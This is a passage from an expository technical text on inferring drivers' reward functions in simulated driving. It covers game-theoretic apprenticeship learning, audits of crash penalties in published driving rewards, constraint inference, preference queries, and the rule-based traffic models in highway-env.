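Syed and Schapire avoided having to infer the sign of the crash weight. They wrote every feature so that more of it is better, such as time spent without contact, and required all the weights to be at least 0 and to add up to 1. They then treated the task as a game. The learner picks a policy ψ, which may be a mixture, and an imaginary opponent picks the weights that make this policy look worst compared with the demonstrator's:

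v\* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

The opponent can give collisions no weight, but it cannot reward them. The learner can always achieve at least 0 by matching the demonstrator, and it can do better only if some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature.

Suppose the features on the toy highway are the number of steps in the right lane and the number of steps without contact. Holding the right lane gives totals of (10, 9), swerving out of it when needed gives (7, 10), and holding the middle lane gives (0, 9). If the demonstrator holds the middle lane and hits whatever is in the way, swerving from the right lane beats the demonstrator by 7 on the first feature and by 1 on the second. The opponent puts all the weight on the second feature, and the learner still wins by 1. No policy can win by more, and every policy that wins by 1 avoids contact completely.

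If the demonstrator stays in the right lane instead, swerving to avoid a collision loses 3 on the right-lane feature and gains 1 on the collision feature. The opponent puts all the weight on the right lane, so the learner does best by copying the demonstrator, collisions included. Knowing that crashes are bad leads the learner to avoid them only if it can still match the demonstrator on every other feature.

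Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shrinks every feature's weight, with larger reductions where that policy did better compared with the demonstrator. Over many rounds, more of the weight goes to features on which the learner is behind. The result is a mixture that gives each policy found the same probability. The number of rounds the proof requires grows with log k, where k is the number of features, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound for the projection algorithm grows roughly with k log k.

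In the three-lane highway simulator, the collision feature is 0 during contact and 1/2 otherwise, the off-road feature is 0 off the road and 1/2 on it, and the speed feature is 1/2, 3/4 or 1. In one test, the demonstrator drove as fast as possible and was indifferent to collisions. In another, the demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. A third test had no demonstrator.

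| Demonstrator | Driving measured | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Projection algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Syed and Schapire's algorithm | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Projection algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Syed and Schapire's algorithm | Medium | 0 | 0 |
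| None | Syed and Schapire's algorithm | Medium | 0 | 0 |

With the fast demonstrator, the algorithm matched the demonstrator's speed and had less than half as many collisions. Removing the rest would presumably have meant slowing down, which the opponent could have punished by putting all the weight on speed. With no demonstrator, the algorithm drove at medium speed and had no collisions.

This may not count as reward inference. With the bad demonstrator, the results are the same on all three measures as with no demonstrator, so the demonstration seems to have contributed nothing. The car avoided crashes because the experimenters had defined the features that way. The final weights don't describe the demonstrator either, because the opponent chooses them to make the learner look bad. In the fast case the algorithm did learn from the driving how much speed to keep, but nothing the demonstrator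 did could have changed the sign of the crash weight.

Syed and Schapire explain how to remove the assumption that crashes are bad. If the experimenter is unsure whether a feature is good or bad, the list should include the feature and its negative. When every feature appears in both forms, v\* is 0 and the algorithm imitates the demonstrator, as the projection algorithm does.

### How large a penalty designers choose

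Someone can know that crashes are bad without knowing how large the penalty should be. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined rewards that researchers had written by hand to train self-driving cars in 19 publications, ten of them in detail. They first compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. They assumed everyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison, seven gave the trip with the crash a higher score.

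The penalties in these seven rewards are small compared with what the car earns by driving. Four of them, all from simulators in which a crash ends the run, are:

| Reward for driving | Penalty for a crash | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per metre of progress | At most 0.00002 | 0.02 mm of progress |
| Up to 1 per step for speed | 10 | Ten steps at top speed |
| Speed in km/h, every tenth of a second | 100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | A third of a second at 30 km/h |
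| 100 for arriving | 50 | Running out of time, which also costs 50 |

The reward in the first row came with CARLA, a widely used simulator of city driving. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway gets about 500 for progress and loses almost nothing for the crash, while the parked car gets 0.

For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. One of them is for crossing a junction. It gives 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision, and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. A car that waits until a 20-second limit expires scores −1. Ignoring the time taken to cross, n successful crossings and one crash are as good as waiting every time when

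n × 1 − 10 = −1 × (n + 1)

This gives n = 4.5, so the reward favours driving if the car makes more than 4.5 successful crossings for each crash. With the 60-second limit that the same researchers used when something blocked the car's view, waiting lowers the reward by 3 and n falls to 1.75. With the longer limit, the reward therefore favours driving even at a higher crash rate, although the crash penalty is the same.

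The other reward, for driving through a crowd, subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. At the average speed that Knox and colleagues assume, the break-even point is about 1 km per collision. (The crash total they print fits a collision at zero speed, which would put the break-even point at 0.2 km.) They describe this reward as the most cautious of the nine, but estimate that a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still break even. They assume that alcohol multiplies the risk of a crash by 37, so the car would crash about 74,000 times as often as a sober driver of that age.

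A practical argument for small penalties is that a car that is still learning crashes often, and it may learn never to move if each crash is penalized too heavily. Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward shouldn't depend on how well the car currently drives. Designers could start with a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. They also note that one of the seven rewards that failed was for a racing game, and they say real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it. All eight research groups that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little attention to how researchers design driving rewards.

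The audit matters for reward inference because the true rewards in simulator tests are also hand-written. A method can pass such a test by perfectly recovering a reward with a tiny crash penalty, even though few real drivers have those preferences. Knox and colleagues suggest applying their checks to learned rewards too, which can be done without knowing the true reward.

For example, under the published weights for the nice style, a step in the right lane adds 0.0318 to the reward, a step on the grass to its right subtracts 0.0035, and a step of contact subtracts 0.0767. Staying in the right lane therefore scores better than driving on the grass unless the car is in contact with others more than 46% of the time. The demonstrator's stated priority was to avoid collisions above all, and the collision weight alone is far too small to reflect that, though the unpublished distance weights may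 compensate.

### Inferring a rule instead of a weight

A constraint is equivalent to a penalty so large that no reward can outweigh it. If a driver has declined every risk so far, a constraint and a penalty of a million explain the behavior equally well. Methods for *inverse constrained reinforcement learning* usually assume the reward is known and look for a constraint that explains why the demonstrator passed up some of it. For example, if a car earns more reward by arriving sooner but never exceeds a certain speed on an empty road, a speed limit is a plausible explanation.

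*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) built a highway test for such methods from HighD, a set of vehicle paths recorded on German motorways. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, the simulator picks a recorded scene at random and gives the tested program control of one car, while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. The car has to reach its destination in time without colliding or leaving the road. The method has to infer a speed limit, a minimum distance to other vehicles, or both. The demonstrations come from programs trained to stay within these limits, so the experimenters know the correct limits, just as they know the true reward when they write it themselves.

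When the demonstrator respected both limits, the learned policies broke them about as rarely as in the tests with a single limit, but collected much less reward. Some loss is unavoidable, because two limits leave the car fewer options. An inferred rule stricter than the real one would also produce few violations and low reward, since a car that hardly moves rarely breaks a speed or distance limit. The benchmark therefore also reports how often the car reaches its destination.

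The test does not include collisions among the rules to infer. This makes sense because every second of driving provides information about speed and distance, whereas collisions are rare even in large collections of real driving. A driver can also keep a minimum distance, but could not obey a strict ban on any risk of collision in even slightly unpredictable traffic without staying parked.

In other methods, the designer supplies the constraints. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) infers a reward from demonstrations and can then find a policy that also obeys a list of predefined rules. After training on the equivalent of 30 minutes of demonstrations, the learned policy changed lanes competently in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Like Syed and Schapire's signs, such rules make the car safer but provide no information about the demonstrator.

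Bhattacharyya and colleagues also chose their forbidden set themselves. They trained simulated drivers on the same US Highway 101 recordings by adversarial imitation, and added a penalty of R for a collision or for leaving the road, and R/2 for braking harder than 3 m/s². A vehicle that breaks several rules at once receives only the largest penalty. They tried values of R between 0 and 5,000 and chose 2,000. In a second version, the penalties for braking and leaving the road grow gradually as the vehicle approaches the limit, and the best R was 1,000. Neither value is an estimate of how much human drivers mind a crash, because the researchers picked whichever R produced the best policy.

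The analysis shows that even if the rules are wrong, the ideal version of the method can reproduce everything the recorded drivers do except actions in the forbidden set. A ban on collisions excludes almost nothing that people do on purpose, but a ban on hard braking may exclude the right response to an emergency.

### Counting crashes

Bhattacharyya and colleagues' simulated drivers had fewer collisions than drivers trained by the same method without penalties. The researchers acknowledge that the penalties could directly explain this. The number of lane changes and the time gaps between vehicles also came closer to the human figures, which they consider stronger evidence because no penalty applied to either. By the same reasoning, a crash count is a more independent test of a method if crashes played no part in its training.

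Crash counts are also hard to compare between simulators. Syed and Schapire report collisions per second, the 2025 adversarial paper reports the percentage of vehicles that collide within ten seconds, and Knox and colleagues use kilometres per collision. Abbeel and Ng report the share of steps in contact, so a long scrape counts for more than a brief hard impact. Their learned "nice" policy was in contact for about one step in 10,000. At 25 m/s and ten steps a second, this is one step of contact every 25 km. If each collision lasted five steps, the car would collide once every 125 km.

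A report of zero crashes should include the number of runs. If a car completes 100 independent runs without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as 3% per run, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 crash-free runs.

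## Where the observed behaviour comes from

Driving behaviour on a simulated highway can come from several kinds of source, and how much researchers know about the preferences behind it depends on the source.

| Source | What the experimenter knows about the true preferences | Where mistakes come from |
|---|---|---|
| A planner that is optimal for the true reward | Everything | It makes none |
| A planner with added noise | Everything, including the amount of noise | A formula |
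| A researcher at the keyboard | Which style they meant to show | Human slips |
| A recruited driver | At most the instructions and the scoring rule | Human slips and unknown habits |
| A person choosing between two simulated drives | Nothing in advance | Inattention, or drives that are hard to tell apart |

An optimal planner is the easiest demonstrator to score against. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) assigns reward weights such as −10 for a pedestrian, −5 for a car and −0.5 for grass, then computes the best route under that reward. But because the planner never makes a mistake, its driving reveals only inequalities such as c > 3a.

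When researchers do the driving, as in the 2004 experiment, they know which style they intended but not what they were trading off. They also know which features the method uses, and may drive in a way that shows those features unusually clearly. This doesn't matter for some purposes. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, fitted reward weights to simulator driving examples to get a reasonable reward for their own simulated car. They were testing whether that car should follow what the cars around it do, so they didn't need to know whether the weights matched anyone's preferences.

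Recruited drivers have real preferences, but experimenters cannot observe them directly. If drivers adopt a scoring rule or an assigned rule, such as the police rule in the Gaussian-process test, experimenters can compare the inferred reward with that rule.

### When the test and the method share a model

On the toy highway, a noisy planner that follows the maximum-entropy formula with weights of (2, −8) takes the careful path 88% of the time, matching the earlier odds of about 7.4 to 1. A method that assumes the same formula recovers the true reward difference of 2 between the two paths from that 88%.

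Testing the method on computer-generated driving shows that the calculation works, and repeating the test with less data shows how many drives the method needs. The test provides no evidence that the method would work on people, because the same formula was used to generate the driving and to interpret it.

A person might always prefer the careful path but take the careless one 12% of the time because they aren't paying attention. The method would infer the same difference of 2 from the same 88%. If the careless path were worse by 20 instead of 2, the formula would predict about two careless choices in a billion, but the distracted driver would still make 12 in a hundred.

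The true rewards can also be built from the method's own assumptions. For a driving test, *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) generated 200 random weight vectors to stand in for users, and used 100 to tune the method and the other 100 to test it. The split guards against tuning the method to particular users, but every simulated user's reward still depends only on features on the method's list. The paper suggests tuning on simulated rewards in the same way before the system is used with real people, which works only if those people resemble the simulated users.

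The test is less circular when the demonstrator is a different kind of program. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), the "human" expert on a crowded highway is a neural network trained to drive with access to the true weights. Its mistakes come from imperfect training rather than the method's own formula, which makes the test somewhat harder, though they may still differ from a person's mistakes.

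### Cautious and short-sighted drivers

Most methods assume that the driver maximises average reward. In *Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption and inferred the driver's attitude to risk along with the costs. Ten people played a simulated driving game. The method reproduced driving styles from roughly risk-neutral to highly risk-averse, and described the participants' driving better than a risk-neutral model did.

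The risk-averse drivers in this model act as if bad outcomes were more likely than they are. Suppose the benefit of overtaking is 1, the true chance of a crash is 0.001 and the driver's crash penalty is 500. The expected value of overtaking is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, but a driver who treats a crash as three times as likely values it at 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and stays behind. A method that assumes the driver is risk-neutral would put the penalty at 1,000 or more.

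That error may do no harm as long as all the risks are small, since a higher penalty and a more pessimistic probability lead to the same choices. But when a crash is certain, pessimism about its probability can't affect the choice. A driver with a penalty of 500 would accept a certain crash to avoid losing 800 of other reward, while a method that had inferred a penalty of 1,000 or more would predict the opposite. Separating caution from dislike of crashing therefore requires choices with very different levels of risk. The better fit for the ten participants is good evidence that a risk-neutral model was missing something, but nobody knew their true penalties, so the experiment couldn't show that the method had separated caution from dislike of crashing correctly.

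Short-sightedness can cause a much larger error in the other direction. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 now but makes a crash unavoidable ten steps later. A driver with a discount factor of 0.5 divides the crash penalty by 1,024, so they take the action even if the penalty is 500. A method that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would estimate the penalty at less than 2.9, making the driver's failure to look ahead look like indifference to crashing. The 47-person highway study described earlier avoided part of this problem by inferring how far ahead people looked.

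### Choosing between two drives

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, asked people to choose between two simulated drives rather than demonstrate a drive or rate one. A person may want an aggressive manoeuvre that they can't perform, or may not know what number to give a drive they have just watched.

The usual model for such choices, named after Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952, gives the probability of choosing drive A over drive B as

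P(A over B) = exp(w · f(A)) / [ exp(w · f(A)) + exp(w · f(B)) ]

This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two possible paths. The choice depends on the difference in reward between them, and when the difference is 0, both are equally likely.

After each answer, the method multiplies the probability of every candidate set of weights by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. In one example, three candidate drivers start out equally likely. The person sees the two drives from the toy highway, swerving (7, 0) and holding the right lane (10, 1), and chooses the one that swerves.

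| Candidate | Weights (right lane, contact) | Reward for swerving minus holding | Chance of choosing the swerve | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | (0.1, −0.9) | 0.6 | 65% | 33% | 46% |
| Indifferent | (0.25, −0.75) | 0 | 50% | 33% | 35% |
| Careless | (0.5, −0.5) | −1.0 | 27% | 33% | 19% |

One answer makes the careful driver more than twice as likely as the careless one. The actual method does this for a continuous range of weights instead of three candidates.

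Driving experiments of this kind use features similar to those in the demonstration studies. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) used distance to the closest lane, speed, heading and distance to other vehicles in a two-dimensional simulator. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) used seven features, including closeness to the edge of the road, a preference for the right lane and a penalty for driving backwards. It also supplemented the comparisons with questions about the features.

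Crash-free driving gives only a lower bound on the crash penalty. Comparisons can also give an upper bound, because a simulator can show a crash without anyone having to cause it. Suppose someone prefers to avoid one step of contact when that means giving up ten steps in the right lane, but not when it means giving up 20. Ignoring noise, their crash penalty is between ten and 20 times their right-lane weight. But, as when driving in a simulator, people may mind a crash less when nobody gets hurt.

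Designers may leave out questions that would reveal some preferences. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* drew its questions from a pool of 7,000, built from 19 reward functions and 40 traffic situations. Each drive shown was the best for some reward function in the set, so the user was in effect comparing reward functions. The researchers had excluded rewards that give the car a reason to crash. This makes the questions more sensible, but it gives a user who doesn't mind crashing little chance to show it.

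### Which pair to show next

A person will answer only a limited number of questions, so Sadigh and colleagues' method constructs each new pair of drives for the person to compare. Each answer lowers the probability of the candidate reward functions that make that answer unlikely, and the total reduction before rescaling is called the *volume removed*. For each pair, the method considers the answer that would remove less volume, and it searches for the pair where this smaller amount is largest. The search covers every drive the simulated car could physically make, rather than a fixed collection of clips.

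In simulated driving, the method converged on the desired reward faster than versions that didn't choose their questions or couldn't construct new drives. Sadigh and colleagues then tested it with real people and found that their inferred rewards were similar to one another. This could mean the participants agreed about driving, or that the features were too coarse to capture their differences.

Three possible questions for the same candidates show a serious flaw in volume removal. The right-hand column gives the *information gain*, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights, in bits.

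| Pair of drives | Careful chooses the first | Indifferent chooses the first | Careless chooses the first | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve, or hold the lane and touch a car | 65% | 50% | 27% | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Clear right lane, or clear middle lane | 73% | 92% | 99% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| The same drive twice | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

Volume removal ranks the useless third question highest. Every candidate assigns each answer a probability of one half, so either answer halves the probabilities of all three candidates, and rescaling restores them to their earlier values. *APReL* (2021), a software library that collects methods for choosing questions, cites earlier work that found this optimisation ill-posed.

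Information gain fixes the problem by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain even if the method already knew the weights:

gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. When both drives are the same, both terms are 1 and the gain is 0. The rule therefore selects questions that are easy for the person but whose answers the method can't predict. In the table, it favours the choice between two clear lanes, which most people would find easier than weighing three steps out of lane against a brief contact.

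*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) compared the two rules in a driving task and other simulations. Information gain learned faster and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Adding an "About Equal" option helped volume removal considerably, because showing the same drive twice no longer counted as an ideal question under that rule, but information gain still learned faster. The method can also stop when the next question is no longer worth asking. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) again found that information gain learned faster with simulated users. It also tested the rules with real people, whose true reward weights are unknown, so at the end of the driving experiment the researchers showed each participant two drives, one optimised for each rule's inferred reward.

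The reduction in wrong answers in simulation is partly a result of the choice formula, which produces more errors on close calls. Real people can also get easy questions wrong. The formula predicts that a careless driver choosing between two clear lanes will pick the middle one only 0.7% of the time, compared with 27% for a careful driver. If the careless driver picks it once by accident, the update multiplies the odds that the driver is careful by 40. A careless driver who answers at random on one question in ten would make this mistake about 6% of the time, eight times as often as the formula predicts.

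Computing a new pair after every answer also makes people wait. Batch versions choose several pairs at once, using the same estimate of the weights. Taking the highest-scoring pairs tends to produce near-duplicates, so *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* selects sets that are informative and varied. But the earlier answers in a batch can't inform the choice of later questions in it.

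Demonstrations can also reduce the number of questions needed. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) used them to estimate the weights roughly, then refined the estimate with comparisons. In numerical experiments, this needed far fewer comparisons than a standard method that started without such an estimate. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) also argues for collecting demonstrations first, because questions chosen without them can be wasted on preferences that the demonstrated driving would have ruled out.

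### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Combining the two kinds of evidence assumes that they reflect the same reward, but a person may want to be driven differently from how they drive. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, using a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen.

Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route that included motorway merges, slow cars ahead and junctions. On a later day, they rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four styles: their own recorded driving, an aggressive style, a defensive style and another participant's driving. Nobody told them that one of the styles was theirs. In a pilot, some people had recognised their own driving from quirks such as a brake that felt tight, so Basu and colleagues adjusted the controls, changed the scenery and smoothed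 the recorded steering.

The researchers scored each driving style's defensiveness using measures such as following distance, braking distance and speed through turns. Overall, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own in at least one of the four test tasks.

In each task, between 80% and 93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own driving. But between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own style. The defensiveness of the style people thought was theirs correlated at 0.86 with that of their preferred style, but at only 0.40 with that of their actual driving.

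The preference for defensive driving was significant in only two of the four tasks when each was analysed separately. In a task with a slow car ahead, several participants had left more room than even the defensive car did, and on average they chose a more aggressive style than their own. One of them complained that their own style left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

The sample was small and mostly aged 18 to 24, and the main statistical test appears to treat about 60 choices as independent although they came from 15 people. Participants could choose only from the styles on offer, so the study can't show exactly how defensive a car they wanted. The simulator didn't move, which may have made high speeds feel less uncomfortable than in a real car. Still, the gap between how people drove and what they chose is large enough to undermine a common use of reward inference, which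 is to watch someone drive and then build a car for that person.

A method that inferred a driver's reward perfectly would let us predict what that driver will do at the next junction. It wouldn't be enough to decide how a self-driving car should carry the same person, because that depends on what they like as a passenger, which more driving data won't reveal. Basu and colleagues conclude that a car would need other kinds of input and guidance from its user.

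Comparisons are an obvious candidate because the person can judge the ride directly, but they have a similar problem. A person who watches two cars from above on a screen may judge them differently from someone sitting inside one. Preferences in the study also changed with the task, so a few comparisons on an empty highway may be a poor guide to how the same person wants to merge into traffic.

### Fast, aggressive and timid racing

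Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used comparisons to teach driving styles in Gran Turismo 7, a detailed racing simulator. They measured success with the trajectory alignment coefficient. If there are no ties, this is the number of pairs of trajectories that a reward ranks in the same order as a person, minus the number it ranks in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. A reward that ranks 90 out of 100 pairs in the same order as the person scores 0.8.

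This measure changes in jumps, which makes it unsuitable for gradual training, so they built a smooth version called Soft-TAC. If d is the preferred drive's total reward minus the other drive's, the two training losses they compared are:

- cross-entropy, the standard choice: log(1 + exp(−d))
- Soft-TAC: 1 − tanh(αd), where α sets how sharply the loss changes

The difference between the two losses is clear when the reward strongly disagrees with a person's answer. At d = −3, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is 0.95, so this one answer has a large effect on the weights. The slope of the Soft-TAC loss with α = 1 is 0.01, so the answer has almost no effect. At d = 3, where the reward agrees with the person, the slopes are 0.05 and 0.01. The contradictory answer therefore affects the weights about 20 times as much as the agreeing one under cross-entropy, but equally under Soft-TAC.

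This helps if the contradictory answers are mistakes. Muslimani and colleagues prove that mislabelled pairs don't change the best reward under Soft-TAC, provided each pair is less than 50% likely to be mislabelled and some reward ranks all the true preferences correctly. The proof applies as α grows without limit, but the experiments used α = 1. A rare but sincere preference can also look like a mistake. If someone likes fast driving except near the police, and the features don't include police, Soft-TAC may learn only that they like fast driving.

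The "preferences" came from two processes. For the fast style, the game's built-in drivers completed 56 solo runs, and a program ranked the runs by lap time to produce 1,429 pairs. No human taste was involved, so the experimenters knew the correct rule exactly. For the other two styles, experts watched 79 races by a program trained to drive in different ways and ranked the races from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 pairs. The experts judged how aggressive the driving looked, not how they would like to drive or be driven.

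The method learned only one or two weights for each style and kept the others fixed:

| Style | Weight | Default | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Progress along the track | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Aggressive | Overtaking | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Aggressive | Collision penalty | 0.5 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Timid | Overtaking | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Timid | Collision penalty | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

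Muslimani and colleagues then trained new drivers on these rewards and tested them in all 552 of the game's cars, although the comparisons had covered only 19. The fast Soft-TAC drivers averaged 270.7 seconds for their best lap, against 276.0 with the default reward and 277.7 with cross-entropy. The aggressive Soft-TAC drivers left the track more often than those trained with the default reward or cross-entropy, and collided more often than those trained with the default reward, but they didn't finish significantly higher. The timid ones had fewer collisions, attempted fewer overtakes and finished further back than drivers trained with the default reward. Their differences from the timid cross-entropy drivers fell just short of significance.

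The learned rewards produce different driving, but their weights are not measures of taste. If laps differ in score only through progress, any positive weight on progress gives the same ranking. The size of the weight matters only when a new driver trades progress off against the fixed penalties. Muslimani and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.5 and 7.0 to how the two losses handle misranked pairs, so the gap reflects the losses more than how much anyone values speed.

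The experimenters also limited every learned weight to between 0 and 15, so the aggressive style's collision penalty could fall to zero but never become a reward, whatever the experts' rankings showed. For every reward, they chose to evaluate the trained drivers that scored best on the intended style. Applying the same rule to every reward keeps the comparison fair, but it probably makes all the styles look more distinct.

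Racing differs from highway driving in ways that affect what the weights mean. In these races, the car starts last and tries to pass 19 opponents, whereas a highway driver may not care about passing anyone. Contact can make a racing car spin and lose time, so a driver with no collision penalty still has some reason to avoid it. Cutting a corner may gain or lose speed, but there are no pedestrians or oncoming traffic to hit. The comparisons and the tests also all used the same 13.6 km circuit, so the results show that the rewards transfer to other cars, but not to other roads.

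### Demonstrations chosen by a teacher

In the studies described so far, the person or program being observed has not tried to make the reward easier to infer. A driving instructor would do so by choosing to demonstrate the manoeuvres that a student has yet to master. Kamalaruban and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated road where only the tested car moved. The road had nine lane types, ranging from a nearly empty highway to stretches with stones, grass, pedestrians, police and a lane reserved for cars with several occupants.

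In one test, the learner had already seen demonstrations with cars and stones and had to learn about grass, pedestrians and the reserved lane. One teacher had exact information about how the learner updated its weights. A second teacher only tested the learner's driving occasionally, then picked the demonstration where the learner's expected reward differed most from the teacher's own. Both taught the learner much faster than random demonstrations did, and in the reserved lane the second teacher did better than the first, despite having less information.

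Kamalaruban and colleagues then changed the true reward so that driving in the reserved lane earned 1, but brought a penalty of 5 if police were present. As with speeding near the police, a weighted sum of separate features can't express this rule. The learner with a linear reward made no progress on it, and the testing teacher kept demonstrating the same lane. Overall results were worse than with random demonstrations. Once the learner could use a more flexible reward, the teacher's choices helped again.

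The teacher in these experiments has to know the true reward to see what the learner has missed. Real drivers can't write theirs down and don't know what the observer has already inferred, so learning from them will usually take more demonstrations than learning from a simulated teacher.

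## How the other vehicles behave

Drivers act on what they expect other vehicles to do, so an observer who infers a driver's preferences also has to assume something about the traffic. Suppose a driver merges in front of another car for a gain of 1. If the driver expects a crash with probability p, their crash penalty is at most 1/p. A driver who thinks the other car will hold its course might expect a crash with probability 0.2, which limits the penalty to 5. If the driver knows the other car will almost certainly yield, the probability might be 0.01, and the limit rises to 100.

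A wrong assumption about what the driver expects other cars to do leads to wrong predictions in other situations. Suppose the driver's true penalty for a crash is 50, and the driver merges because the other car will yield. An observer who thinks the driver expected the other car to hold its course would infer a penalty below 5. The observer would predict that this driver will accept a 10% chance of a crash for another gain of 1. The driver would actually refuse, because the expected penalty from that risk is 5.

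### Four kinds of surrounding traffic

| Kind | How the other vehicles move | What they do when the tested car cuts in |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | Each keeps its speed and lane | Drive into it |
| Rule-based | A formula sets their speed and lane | Brake as the formula dictates |
| Replayed | Each follows its recorded path | Carry on as recorded |
| Learned or game-playing | A trained policy, or a model of drivers who anticipate one another | Depends on the training data or the model |

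Constant-speed traffic takes the least computation, because every vehicle's position is known in advance. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically move vehicles by simple rules or by replaying recorded traffic. The rules capture important overall patterns of traffic, but not how much individual drivers differ.

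Replay causes a particular problem for reward inference, which has to judge the options a driver turned down as well as the one they chose. If the driver merged, the recording shows the other car making room, so merging looks perfectly safe. If the driver waited, the recorded car may drive straight through the gap, so merging looks like a certain crash. The limits on the crash penalty then become:

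| Assumed behaviour of the other car | If the driver merged | If the driver waited |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its course (crash probability 0.2) | Below 5 | Above 5 |
| Yields (0.01) | Below 100 | Above 100 |
| Follows the recording (0 or 1) | No limit | Above 1 |

When the other vehicles replay recorded motion, the driver's choice is almost no evidence of how much they mind crashing. The same survey argues that traffic simulation needs models that stay valid when someone intervenes in the scene. Reward inference needs the models to stay valid for every alternative being considered.

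### The rules and rewards in highway-env

The shared simulator that Leurent released in 2018 uses rule-based traffic by default. Farama Foundation's *Highway*, the current documentation for its standard road, gives a default of 50 vehicles and four lanes. The vehicles follow one another according to the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write it in this form:

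acceleration = A · [ 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (G/g)² ]

G = g₀ + τv − vr / (2√(AB))

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ is the speed it would reach on an empty road, g is the gap to the vehicle in front, and G is the gap it aims for. The target gap starts from a minimum distance g₀ and adds the distance the vehicle travels in τ seconds. The last term uses r, the front vehicle's speed minus v, so the target gap grows when the vehicle is catching up. A and B are the normal rates of acceleration and braking.

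*Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* uses the same formula with a minimum distance of 1 metre, τ = 0.5 seconds, A = 3 m/s² and B = 2.5 m/s². Suppose a car is travelling at its preferred speed of 25 m/s when the tested car moves into its lane 20 metres ahead. If the tested car is also travelling at 25 m/s, the target gap is 13.5 metres and the car behind slows gently, at 1.4 m/s². If the tested car is travelling at 20 m/s, the target gap is 36 metres and the car behind brakes at 9.9 m/s², about as hard as a car can on a dry road.

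The vehicles choose their lanes by a second rule, MOBIL, published in 2007. A vehicle changes lane if its own gain in acceleration, plus a *politeness* factor times the gains and losses of the vehicles behind, exceeds a threshold, and if the change would not force the vehicle behind it in the new lane to brake too hard. For example, if a lane change would raise a vehicle's acceleration by 1 m/s² and lower only that new follower's, by 1.4 m/s², the total is 1 with a politeness of 0 and −0.4 with a politeness of 1, so the more polite vehicle stays in its lane. By setting the politeness factor, the experimenter gives preferences to the surrounding traffic as well as to the tested driver.

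The default reward for the tested car has few terms:

| Event | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Driving at 30 m/s, falling to 0 at 20 m/s | 0.4 |
| Driving in the rightmost lane, falling to 0 in the leftmost | 0.1 |
| Changing lane | 0 |
| Collision | −1 |

A run lasts up to 40 seconds, with one decision a second. A crash ends the run, but leaving the road does not by default. The software rescales the reward so that −1 becomes 0 and 0.5 becomes 1. An older version of Farama Foundation's code also multiplies the result by a term for being on the road, so a step off the road gets a reward of 0.

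Farama Foundation's *Rewards* justifies the rescaling partly by saying that shifting a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. It also says the software forbids negative rewards because they might encourage a program to crash early. These reasons conflict, because shifting a reward can change the best policy when a crash ends the run.

The effect can be large. Suppose ten steps remain, and the tested car is in the leftmost lane at 20 m/s. It could speed up to 30 m/s for the rest of the run, but with some chance of crashing on the first step. Without discounting, the totals are:

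| | Original reward | Rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|
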